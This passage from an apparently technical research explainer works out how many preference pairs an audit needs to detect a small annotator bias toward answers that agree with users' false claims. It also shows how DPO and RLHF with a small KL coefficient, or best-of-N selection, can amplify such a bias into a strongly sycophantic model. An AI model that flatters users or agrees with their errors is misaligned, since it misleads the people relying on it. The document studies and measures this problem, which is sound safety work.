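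The same formula applies to label audits, because each mixed pair also has two possible outcomes and a null hypothesis of 50%. Two models differ in many ways at once, and the median margin among Lee's 34 Arena pairs was 32 points, which 26 judgements would detect. Agreement is only one feature among many, so its effect tends to be smaller, and every bias in the table of real datasets would fall in Lee's hard group.

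Ties also mean something different in an audit. In Lee's data, a tie means that a voter judged neither answer better. Ties are more common when models are evenly matched (a median of 21% of votes in the close group, against 11% overall), and counting each as half a vote for each side shrinks the estimated margins. In an audit, most of the discarded pairs are not mixed, so dropping them wastes only the labour of grading them.

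Lee had good reason to treat judgements as independent, since more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. Preference datasets often reuse prompts and annotators, so assuming independence can have much larger consequences there.

Biases in opposite directions both add to total KL divergence, because it depends on the square of each bias. A lean of +9 points in one half of a dataset and −9 in the other contributes as much as a uniform lean of 9. In a simple count of wins, the two leans cancel out, as with accepted premises in HH-RLHF, so the auditor has to test the halves separately to detect them.

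### What low power does to the findings that pass

A small audit can miss biases, and it distorts the size of those it detects. With 1,000 mixed pairs, only estimates of at least 3.1 points reach significance, so if the true bias is 2 points, every significant result overstates it.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The rate of sign errors is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Their formulas give these values for a two-sided audit of 1,000 mixed pairs:

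| True bias | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 89% | 5.3 points | 1.1 | Almost never |
| 3 points | 48% | 4.3 points | 1.4 | Almost never |
| 2 points | 24% | 4.0 points | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 1 point | 10% | 3.8 points | 3.8 | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 6% | 3.7 points | 7.5 | 19% |

The values in the third column hardly change. Whether the true bias is 3 points or half a point, a significant estimate averages around 4, so we can infer very little about the true bias from the size of the estimate. At 80% power, by contrast, Gelman and Carlin put the exaggeration at only 12% and the chance of a sign error at about one in a million.

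Gelman and Carlin give an example that also involves a proportion. A survey of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. Gelman and Carlin judged from earlier research on sex ratios that any real difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from such a survey would overstate the difference about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

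They also describe how the error compounds when researchers use a significant estimate to plan the next study. Suppose a first audit of 1,000 pairs finds a bias of 4 points when the true bias is 2. The formula then gives about 1,230 pairs for the follow-up, a quarter of what the true bias requires. With only 29% power, the follow-up will probably not detect the bias, and the developer may conclude that the problem has gone away.

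Pilot studies carry a similar risk. Lee suggests estimating the margin from 30 to 100 decisive judgements, and gives an example in which one model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, implying that the full study needs about 731. The 95% interval for that pilot runs from −8 to +20 points. A pilot is still a useful screen for models that may differ by 30 points, but an estimate from 100 mixed pairs has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to distinguish a 2-point bias from none. Larger audits of comparable datasets are a better basis for planning, and it makes sense to try several values of δ.

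*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Gelman and Carlin's measures help little in designing a study or interpreting its results. It prefers to warn of inflated estimates with the critical effect size or an estimate adjusted for selection. The critical effect size is practical for auditors because they can calculate it from the number of pairs alone, without guessing the true bias. The article attributes the inflation to selective reporting of significant results. An auditor who always publishes the estimate and its interval, significant or not, avoids that selection, and over many audits the estimates will average to the true bias.

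### Reading a sample or reading everything

All these numbers apply when the pairs are a sample from a larger population. A developer can often grade the entire dataset with an automated grader, and whether power still matters then depends on what the audit is meant to establish.

Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 mixed pairs and the agreeing answer won 1,040 of them. An auditor who has read all of them knows that the dataset leans toward agreement by exactly 2 points, apart from any grading errors. There is no sampling error, so a significance test would add nothing to that measurement. A model trained on the dataset will be exposed to that imbalance whether it came from the annotators' preferences or from chance.

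If the developer wants to know whether these annotators favour agreement, or whether the next batch will show the same bias, the 2,000 pairs are again a sample. The 95% interval for the annotators' bias is −0.2 to +4.2 points, which includes zero. Gelman and Carlin suggest thinking of the true effect as the result of an imaginary, infinitely large study, so the researcher has to say what population that study would sample. For a future batch, the population is all the choices these annotators might make about prompts and answers of this kind.

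Reading part of a fixed dataset falls between the two. Uncertainty about the dataset's own imbalance shrinks as the unread portion shrinks, and the finite population correction accounts for this. *Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary epidemiology institute NIVEDI, gives the corrected sample size as n divided by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where n is the uncorrected requirement and N is the number of mixed pairs in the dataset. For a 2-point bias and 10,000 mixed pairs, the requirement falls from 4,900 to about 3,300. With a million mixed pairs, it barely changes. The correction does not apply to conclusions about annotators or future batches.

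Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 10,964 of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Grading the rest would establish how far the released labels lean, according to the same grader, but it would provide less evidence about labels collected in another way. Zhang and colleagues designed the answers in each set to differ in the values they express, because answers sampled independently tend to resemble each other. If a developer hired the same annotators but sampled answers in the usual way, the annotators would face different choices, so the bias and the share of mixed pairs could both change.

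## How do labelling errors, overlapping features and shared annotators raise the number?

The minimum of 4,900 mixed pairs for a 2-point bias rises once an audit allows for grading errors, overlapping features and annotators who each label many pairs. Under moderate guesses about all three, an audit of many features needs between 49,000 and 89,000 mixed pairs, or about 160,000 to 300,000 pairs in total.

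### Few pairs are mixed

An auditor has to grade more ordinary pairs when mixed pairs are rarer. In Community Alignment, for example, an auditor has to grade 10,500 ordinary pairs to get 3,200 mixed ones.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if it contains mixed pairs for that feature. Annotators express the preference if the feature predicts which answer they choose.

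The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, to list the measurable preferences in seven datasets. Its input was the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. It learned 32 features per dataset, and a language model then described each feature in words. About four features were active in an average pair, so the average feature separates the answers in one pair in eight. At that rate, finding 4,900 mixed pairs requires grading about 39,000 pairs.

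Among the features the team lists, the share of pairs that differ ranges from 4% (giving substantive information about abortion, in PRISM) to 45% (headings, lists and bold type, in Chatbot Arena). Features related to confidence fall in between. In HH-RLHF, 23% of pairs differ in whether an answer expresses uncertainty or deflects the question, and 12% of pairs from Reddit differ in whether an answer is definitive and unqualified.

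The share of mixed pairs depends heavily on how the developer generates the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differ more in content. A developer can therefore check the share, and change how the answers are sampled, before paying for any labels.

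A higher mixed share is useful only if the extra pairs really are mixed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, classed 45% of its Community Alignment pairs as mixed, compared with 30% for the main grader. The win–loss gap was about 1.5 points with both graders, so δ fell from 2.5 to 1.6. Claude would have produced roughly this result by splitting many ties at random. Because δ is the gap divided by twice the mixed share, the total number of pairs needed to audit a fixed gap is proportional to that share. An auditor relying on Claude's labels would therefore have to grade 50% more pairs than one relying on the main grader's.

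### The grader makes mistakes

Suppose an AI grader picks the wrong answer as the more agreeable one with probability e, whichever answer the annotator chose. A win for agreement then becomes a recorded loss with probability e, and a loss becomes a win equally often. If the true share of wins is p, the recorded share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

These errors shrink an existing bias from δ to (1 − 2e)δ, where e is the error rate, but they do not create one, because an even split stays even. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the visible bias, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². At an error rate of 10%, a 2-point bias appears as 1.6 points, and the audit needs 1.56 times as many mixed pairs, or about 7,700. The factor is 1.23 at an error rate of 5% and 2.78 at 20%.

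The 10% is an assumption, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report how often one of their graders reversed another's verdict.

Labelling errors do more damage when the feature is rare. Suppose a grader marks each answer yes or no for inappropriate agreement and is wrong 8% of the time, independently for each answer. Suppose also that 15% of pairs are truly mixed, meaning only one answer has the feature, and the rest are tied. The grader will almost never reverse a mixed pair, since that takes two mistakes. But a single mistake makes a tied pair look mixed, and tied pairs are so common that about half of the apparently mixed pairs would be false. This would halve the visible bias, and the auditor would have to grade about 2.4 times as many pairs in total as with an error-free grader.

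### Mistakes that depend on the choice

More data can overcome random reversals, but if the error rate depends on which answer the annotator chose, a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate. For example, a grader might reverse 8% of the pairs that the agreeing answer won and 12% of those it lost, an average of about 10%. If the labels are perfectly balanced, the recorded share of wins is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 52%, which looks like a 2-point bias although none exists. If the two error rates are swapped, a real 2-point bias is recorded as a share of 49.6%.

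Such errors could arise if the auditor lets the grader see which answer won, because the grader may then rate the winner more generously. Hiding the label prevents this, but good writing may still both appeal to the annotator and lead the grader to rate an answer as more agreeable than it is.

The average labelling error does not show whether errors bias a comparison between groups. In an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a language model scores one group slightly too high and another too low by the same amount. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that errors related to the variables under study can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign.

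Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that ignoring an AI's labelling errors can substantially bias later analysis even when its accuracy is above 90%. A majority vote among several graders may reduce mistakes, but those that remain can still depend on the outcome. Their correction uses at least three graders in place of trusted human labels. It assumes that the graders' errors are independent once the true label and measured properties of the text are taken into account. This assumption may fail if all the graders favour polished prose.

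Sharma and colleagues wrote that errors in GPT-4's feature labels were probably not a significant problem because their dataset was large. A large dataset makes it easier to detect an effect that random errors have weakened, but it does not restore the effect to its true size or correct errors that depend on which response was chosen. They also got qualitatively similar results with Claude 2 as the grader, which is more reassuring because it makes it less likely that a quirk of GPT-4 caused the results.

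An auditor can at least calculate how large the labelling errors would have to be to explain a result. In a study of how users react to refusals, *RAW* (2026) calculates how much outcome-related mislabelling would reverse the sign of each result, and compares that with how often a second AI judge disagreed with the first. In one group of conversations, the second judge relabelled 82% of those that the first had marked as refusals. In a label audit, the false bias is half the difference between the two error rates. A difference of 4 percentage points would therefore produce a 2-point bias where none exists, and a difference of almost 18 points would be needed to produce the 8.8-point bias in HH-RLHF.

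Estimating the two error rates requires people to check some of the grader's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for correcting an AI judge's results with a human-labelled calibration set. In a label audit, it becomes

corrected share of wins = (recorded share − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

where e₁ is the error rate on pairs that the agreeing answer won and e₀ the rate on pairs it lost. The corrected share carries uncertainty from both samples, and AI grading can shrink only one of them. With both error rates near 10%, their variance formula implies that detecting a 2-point bias takes about 2,800 human-checked mixed pairs, even if the AI grades an unlimited number. People working without an AI grader would need 4,900, so the grader saves less than half of the human work.

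An auditor can test for a bias without a calibration set by assuming that labelling errors are unrelated to annotators' choices. But if the measured bias is small, even a small correlation between errors and choices could explain it.

### Agreement overlaps with other features

If agreeing answers also tend to be longer and warmer, a regression that holds length and warmth fixed has to learn about agreement from the pairs in which these features part company. The variance inflation factor gives the cost:

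1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in agreement across pairs that the other features predict. The formula comes from linear regression, but logistic regression behaves similarly when choices are close to evenly split. If the other features predict half the variation, the audit needs twice as many mixed pairs.

Many weak overlaps can together raise the number substantially. One feature with a correlation of 0.3 with agreement raises it by only 10%. But 22 features that are uncorrelated with each other, each with a correlation of 0.15 with agreement, give an R² of about 0.5, which roughly doubles the number.

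Sharma and colleagues found little sign of serious overlap among most of their features. The exception was the two questions behind their combined agreement feature, whose estimated effects had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair. An R² of 0.5 may therefore overstate the overlap in that dataset, though weak correlations between pairs of effects do not rule out an R² that high.

Holding features fixed can also shrink the bias, as it probably did in HH-RLHF, and a smaller bias takes more pairs to detect. Variance inflation does not account for these additional pairs.

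Deciding which features to hold fixed is harder, and collecting more data will not settle it. Length is a fairly easy case, because annotators may like long answers for reasons unrelated to agreement. Movva and colleagues control only for length, and they describe even that control as optional.

Accuracy is harder to adjust for. When a user says that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, agreeing means being wrong, so there are hardly any pairs in which an agreeing answer and a correcting one are equally accurate. A regression that holds accuracy fixed must therefore estimate the bias mostly from other conversations, such as those about taste, and extrapolate to the cases where the user is wrong, which matter most. Warmth may be part of what the developer means by flattery, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the bias that the audit is meant to detect.

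In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found sustainability mentioned in answers to questions about formal outfits and building a website, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant content. An audit that held relevance fixed might find no dislike of sustainability. A model trained on the labels could still learn to avoid the subject because, as the researchers note, a feature does not have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it.

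The unadjusted count is therefore useful to a developer worried about what a model might learn, even where it is a poor guide to the annotators' motives. An adjusted estimate is better for deciding whether to rewrite the annotators' instructions. The auditor should choose which to use before looking at the results, as with the choice of test.

### Annotators label many pairs

Two labels from the same annotator tell an auditor less than two labels from different people, because some annotators like agreement more than others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between annotators. If each annotator labels m mixed pairs, the required number grows by the design effect:

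1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 mixed pairs per annotator and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 2.98. Even a correlation this small means that annotators' biases have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the average bias is 2 points, one annotator might pick the agreeing answer 59% of the time and another 45%.

Extra labels from the same annotator soon add little. At ρ = 0.02, one annotator's labels on 100 mixed pairs are equivalent to about 34 independent labels, and labels on 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 48. The equivalent number never exceeds 50, however many pairs the annotator labels. The same budget is better spent on hiring more annotators and giving each fewer pairs.

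Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each feature varies between annotators in Community Alignment, which gives some evidence about realistic values of ρ. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation ranged from 0.07 for the least divisive features to 0.42 for writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Annotators disliked paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred them. For two answers that differ by one standard deviation in the feature, these figures correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.001 to 0.04, and pairs with a larger difference would have a higher ρ. The published list does not include agreement with the user, but a focus on emotions and empathy was among the least divisive features, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A ρ of 0.02 is therefore plausible for agreement, but still a guess.

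The design effect matters when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about annotators in general or about a new batch of labels from new annotators, but not when the auditor only wants to measure the bias in a fixed set of labels.

Stress could also shift many annotators' judgements at once, because they often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out in their audit framework for rater state. In their example, 1,000 raters supply one label each and are grouped into five clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. By the usual formula, an audit of that size could reliably detect a bias only if it were at least 20 points. Doubling the number of raters in each cluster would raise the effective sample to only 49.

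In their model, correlation between raters' errors makes the average bias harder to estimate but does not change it. If 20% of labels come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 points, the dataset shifts by 3 points either way. Quality checks that look for disagreement between raters will not remove this shift, because raters who shift together still agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change across many raters at once after a new rubric or a run of upsetting prompts. Drift that persists after accounting for the topic, the model version and the rubric would support their hypothesis, and stable preferences would weaken it. The audit needs timestamps and, for the most informative tests, rater identities, which public datasets often lack.

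Nobody has directly measured the correlation (ρ) among annotators who label preferences. For agreement, 0.1 seems high, since it would mean that clusters' biases have a standard deviation of 16 points. HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment used very different annotators, and their measured biases are all within 7 points of each other. But when there are few clusters, even a small correlation limits how much information extra labels can add. With five vendors and ρ = 0.005, the labels can never carry more information than 1,000 independent ones, so no number of pairs would reliably reveal a 2-point bias across vendors of that kind.

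### Many tests and small slices

An auditor who tests 23 features, as many as Sharma and colleagues used, and applies the 5% level to each has about a 69% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and none of the features has any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 23 features, each test must then reach the 0.22% level, which moves the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.07. Keeping 80% power takes

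(3.07 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.94

times as many pairs. If the auditor applies the correction but stays with 4,900 mixed pairs, the power to detect a 2-point bias falls from 80% to 40%.

The required sample size grows slowly as more features are tested. Correcting for multiple tests multiplies it by 2.04 for 32 features, the number that Movva and colleagues' method learns for each dataset, and by only about 3 for 1,000. A developer who names agreement in advance as the only feature under test does not need the correction, even if the regression includes 22 other features as controls.

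Sharma and colleagues used a prior that pulls effects toward zero, which can hide small biases. It was a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.01 on the log-odds, which they chose by how well the model predicted held-out choices. If the features do not overlap, this prior moves the most probable estimate of δ toward zero by about 100/n, where n is the number of mixed pairs. With 4,900 mixed pairs, that is enough to erase a 2-point bias, which a simple count of wins would detect 80% of the time. A small effect in such a regression is therefore weak evidence that annotators are indifferent to the feature.

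Slices, meaning subsets of the data such as invalid claims about moral questions, have the opposite problem of too few pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report slices with more than 100 pairs. If 30 of 100 pairs are mixed, the minimum detectable bias is 1.4/√30, or about 26 points, so the agreeing answer would have to win 76% of the mixed pairs. With the same mixed share, the minimum is 8 points for a slice of 1,000 pairs, and detecting a 2-point bias takes over 16,000 pairs in every slice.

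Showing that two slices differ is even harder, because the difference between two estimates has twice the variance of either one. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 9,800 mixed pairs in each slice. An auditor who finds a significant bias for valid claims and no significant bias for invalid ones has not shown that the annotators treat them differently.

### Combining the corrections

The table multiplies the corrections for a 2-point bias, leaving slices aside.

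| Correction | Assumption | Factor | Mixed pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two-sided test, 80% power | – | 4,900 |
| Grader reversals | 10% of mixed pairs, at random | 1.56 | 7,700 |
| Overlapping features | R² = 0.5 | 2.00 | 15,300 |
| Shared annotators | 100 mixed pairs each, ρ = 0.02 | 2.98 | 45,600 |
| Many features | Bonferroni for 23 tests | 1.94 | 89,000 |

If 30% of pairs are mixed, the auditor has to grade about 300,000 pairs. Under these assumptions, an audit with 4,900 mixed pairs could reliably detect only a bias of at least 8.5 points.

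Multiplying the three factors probably overstates the total. Grader errors and overlapping features make each label less informative, but they do not make annotators differ more from one another, so the annotator term should be added to the product of the other two. This lowers the combined factor from 9.3 to about 5.1 and the requirement to about 49,000 mixed pairs, or 160,000 pairs in total. The calculation assumes that annotators vary as much in the adjusted preference as in the raw one.

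Other interactions are harder to quantify. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the features overlap. The design effect depends on the number of mixed pairs each annotator labels, so it falls from 2.98 to 1.58 if only 30 of each person's 100 pairs are mixed. But if a grader mismarks warmth or length, the regression cannot fully adjust for them, and adding more pairs will not fix that.

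Several of the factors also depend on what the developer wants to know. To test whether a large fixed dataset leans toward agreement, with one feature named in advance and no adjustment for others, an auditor needs to allow only for grader errors and the share of pairs that are mixed. This requires about 7,700 mixed pairs, or 25,500 pairs in total.

Public datasets are small compared with the larger figures. Judging by their names, the two Chatbot Arena releases that Movva and colleagues used contain about 100,000 and 140,000 votes. Community Alignment has 233,319 four-way choices, but the user made a claim to agree with in only about 22% of those that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled. At that rate, the full dataset would yield about 51,000 usable choices. The smallest bias that an audit of all of them could reliably detect is between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how the corrections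 combine and how much independent information each four-way choice provides. The researchers measured a bias of 2.5 points in this dataset.

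## Why can a bias too small to detect still change the trained model?

A bias too small for an audit to detect can still change the trained model, because the audit's sensitivity depends on the number of pairs, while the effect of training depends on the size of the bias divided by the KL penalty coefficient, β. An audit needs about 19,600 mixed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point bias. In theory, a bias of that size can raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 20% to 27% at one common setting of β, and to 93% at another. Real training probably stops well short of 93%.

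### How the KL penalty amplifies a preference

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which is also the starting point for DPO, is

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

where π₀ is again the starting model's probability and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the equation for an agreeing answer by the one for a correcting answer removes Z:

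odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp((r(agree) − r(correct))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in rewards equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a judge prefers the agreeing answer. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β) ≈ exp(4δ/β)

The approximation works for small biases because each percentage point above 50% adds about 0.04 to the log-odds. The same factor applies to all agreeing and correcting answers taken together, if the two groups are otherwise equally good.

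Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, when there are two possible answers, the trained model gives each with a probability proportional to π₀ × p^(1/β), where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and p is the share of judges who prefer it. They put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of judges prefer one of two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

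Small biases grow in the same way. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training, starting from 20%.

| Bias (δ) | Mixed pairs needed to detect it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 78,500 | 20.3% | 23% | 65% |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 20.6% | 27% | 93% |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 21.3% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 5 points | 785 | 23.4% | 65% | Almost 100% |

If a developer cuts β to a tenth of its value, a bias one-tenth as large has the same effect on the model, but detecting it takes a hundred times as many preference pairs.

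Without a KL penalty, the model that maximises average reward always gives the preferred answer, however small the preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split annotators 51 to 49, where this model gives the first every time. With a penalty weight of β = 1, a model that started out giving both equally often would match the annotators' split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with automatic checkers that make mistakes. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers ends at either 0 or 100%. With any positive β, it settles in between, but it can be very close to 100%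 when β is tiny.

Developers often want amplification. If annotators pick the correction in 60% of mixed pairs, the optimal model at β = 0.1 agrees with the user only 0.4% of the time, down from 20%. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, probably in large part through random error, and that overweighting the majority then cancels individual mistakes, as a vote does. The same process amplifies a slight majority whether it reflects good judgement or a taste for flattery.

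### The values of β in current use

Recent work on standard DPO still uses values near the top of that range. *GAW-PO* (2026) sets β to 0.1 for its DPO baseline. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on two open Swiss models, uses 0.1 for online DPO. In online DPO, the model being trained writes new answers and an AI judge picks the best and worst of them. The labels do not exist until training is under way, so a developer can audit the judge beforehand but not the labels.

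Other recipes use a β of 5 or more, but on a different scale, so the larger number doesn't by itself mean a stronger penalty. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratio log(π/π₀) over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in an answer. The length-normalised version divides that sum by the number of tokens. The reason, according to *Limite 1B* (2026), is that the sum grows with length, so the reward gap between a long answer and a short one partly reflects length instead of quality.

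*Limite 1B* uses this version with β = 5, as does *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) for a model from the open OLMo family. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), seven of eight open models use β = 5 and the eighth uses 0.5. Xu and colleagues set β to 25 in the offline stage for their larger model.

When both answers have n tokens, length-normalised DPO with β = 5 gives the same loss as standard DPO with β = 5/n. A length-normalised β of 5 corresponds to a standard β of 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens, 0.02 for 250 tokens and 0.01 for 500, while a length-normalised β of 25 corresponds to 0.1 for 250 tokens. Most of these recipes therefore fall within or near the range that Slocum and colleagues gave. The conversion is rough because the two answers usually differ in length. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized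 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, also warn that matching the two coefficients numerically does not make the KL regularisation equal.

Length-normalised DPO should therefore amplify the same bias more when answers are longer. With β = 5 and a 2-point bias, agreement rises under the formula from 20% to 36% if all answers have 50 tokens, and to 93% if they all have 250.

Some reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. Xu and colleagues, for example, omit it in an experiment on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. But the rewards in that experiment come mostly from programs that check the answer, so a bias in preference labels cannot affect them.

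### How close training comes to the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and a rough calculation suggests that real training would not get close to the optimum at β = 0.1. The calculation assumes that the rewards of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This spread fits the 72% accuracy that Sharma and colleagues reported for a reward model on HH-RLHF, if that model was well calibrated. Multiplying the distribution by exp(reward/β) raises the average reward by 1/β, or 10 standard deviations. The starting model would produce an answer that good about once in 10²³ attempts. At β = 0.01 the rise would be 100 standard deviations, so the last column of the table is best read as a limit.

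A rise of 2 standard deviations is more plausible. The exact solution for β = 0.5 would give a rise of that size, and a 2-point bias would then increase agreement from 20% to only 23%. That increase is closer to the average of about 4 points that Yang and colleagues measured.

This calculation assumes that agreement and quality improve together, though a model may learn to agree much more easily than it learns to be right. If the model can change how often it agrees without changing anything else, it gains by doing so until agreement reaches 36%, even if it cannot otherwise improve its answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point about models that cannot reach the exact optimum. When β is small, the objective favours the reachable model with the higher reward, almost regardless of how far that model has moved from the starting model.

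Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised learning. With a 2-point bias and β = 0.1, a run that stops halfway to the optimum on this scale would raise agreement to 27%. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that early stopping can only lessen the distortion, because the optimum itself is distorted. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the problem to the target distribution, which tends to concentrate on a few answers when the penalty is weak.

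Reasonable lower and upper guesses for a 2-point bias at β = 0.1 are 23% and 36%. The figure for a real model depends on how readily it learns to agree.

### When rewards favour agreement

So far every agreeing answer has had the same advantage. Real answers vary, and Shapira and colleagues prove what happens in general. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so that their 10 is 0.1, and the formulas below are converted.) Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Their first theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement on a prompt:

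change = Cov(A, exp(reward/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the same answers. The result follows from the exact solution, which weights each answer by exp(reward/β)/Z. If agreeing answers tend to have larger weights, their share rises.

With only two kinds of answer, the covariance can be written out:

change = q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

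Here q is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when q is 50% and is zero when q is 0% or 100%. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model will hardly change if it is already confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

The protection from a low starting probability depends on β. If a model agrees with a false claim 0.1% of the time, a 2-point bias at β = 0.1 raises that to 0.2%. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would agree 75% of the time. The protection is complete only if the starting probability is exactly zero.

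Xiao and colleagues found that when they compared two randomly generated answers, the starting model often gave one a much higher probability than the other, so the relative probability was near 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since longer texts have lower probabilities. The finding does not mean that the total share of answers that agree with the user is close to 0 or 100%.

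When the KL penalty is strong, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, and the formula becomes simpler:

change ≈ q(1 − q) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers) / β

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers, which is the mean-gap condition. Across several prompts, the change in agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and reward for each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

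### Why a share of wins can point the wrong way

To connect the reward gap to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P/(1 − P))

where P is the chance that judges prefer the agreeing answer in that pair. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly, log(P/(1 − P)) is the difference between the two rewards. Averaging it over all mixed pairs gives exactly the gap in average reward. An average of win rates does not, because a strong preference counts for much more in log-odds. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 99% adds 4.6.

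When every pair is close to evenly balanced, B is about 4δ, so the choice of measure hardly matters. But suppose nine in ten corrections are clumsy and lose to agreement 60–40, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% = 54.1% of mixed pairs, and an audit would measure a 4.1-point bias toward it. Yet the average log-odds of agreement winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, which favours correction. Training at β = 1 would cut agreement from 20% to about 2%, because the model learns to write the excellent corrections.

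Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur even when agreeing answers win nearly every comparison. In their construction, the exceptions are a few agreeing answers that almost always lose. This case is less reassuring, because a strongly optimised model can stop giving those few answers and give the usual agreeing ones instead.

However, B determines the direction of change only under weak optimisation. The authors show that the direction can reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because exp(reward/β) gives increasing weight to the highest-reward answers. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 0.1 and most agreeing answers have 0, but one agreeing answer in twenty is so charming that it has 0.5. Agreement wins 48.1% of mixed pairs, so both the win rate and B favour correction. At β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%, but at β = 0.1, it rises to 43%. A larger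 audit would only confirm the slight bias toward correction. To predict the rise, the auditor would have to examine charming flattery separately.

The same mechanism works without any further training when a developer uses best-of-N, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is then

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

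where U is an answer's rank by reward among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability U^(N − 1). As N grows, only answers near the top stand a chance.

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the answers rank, so the effect of a small bias depends on how much the answers differ in other ways. With a 2-point bias, the reward advantage of agreeing is 0.08. If other features give rewards a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises agreement from 20% to about 22%, and best-of-100 raises it to about 23%. If the answers are equal in everything else, even the smallest advantage means an agreeing answer is picked whenever one is drawn. Best-of-10 would then pick an agreeing answer 89% of the time.

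### Whether the reward model learns so small a gap

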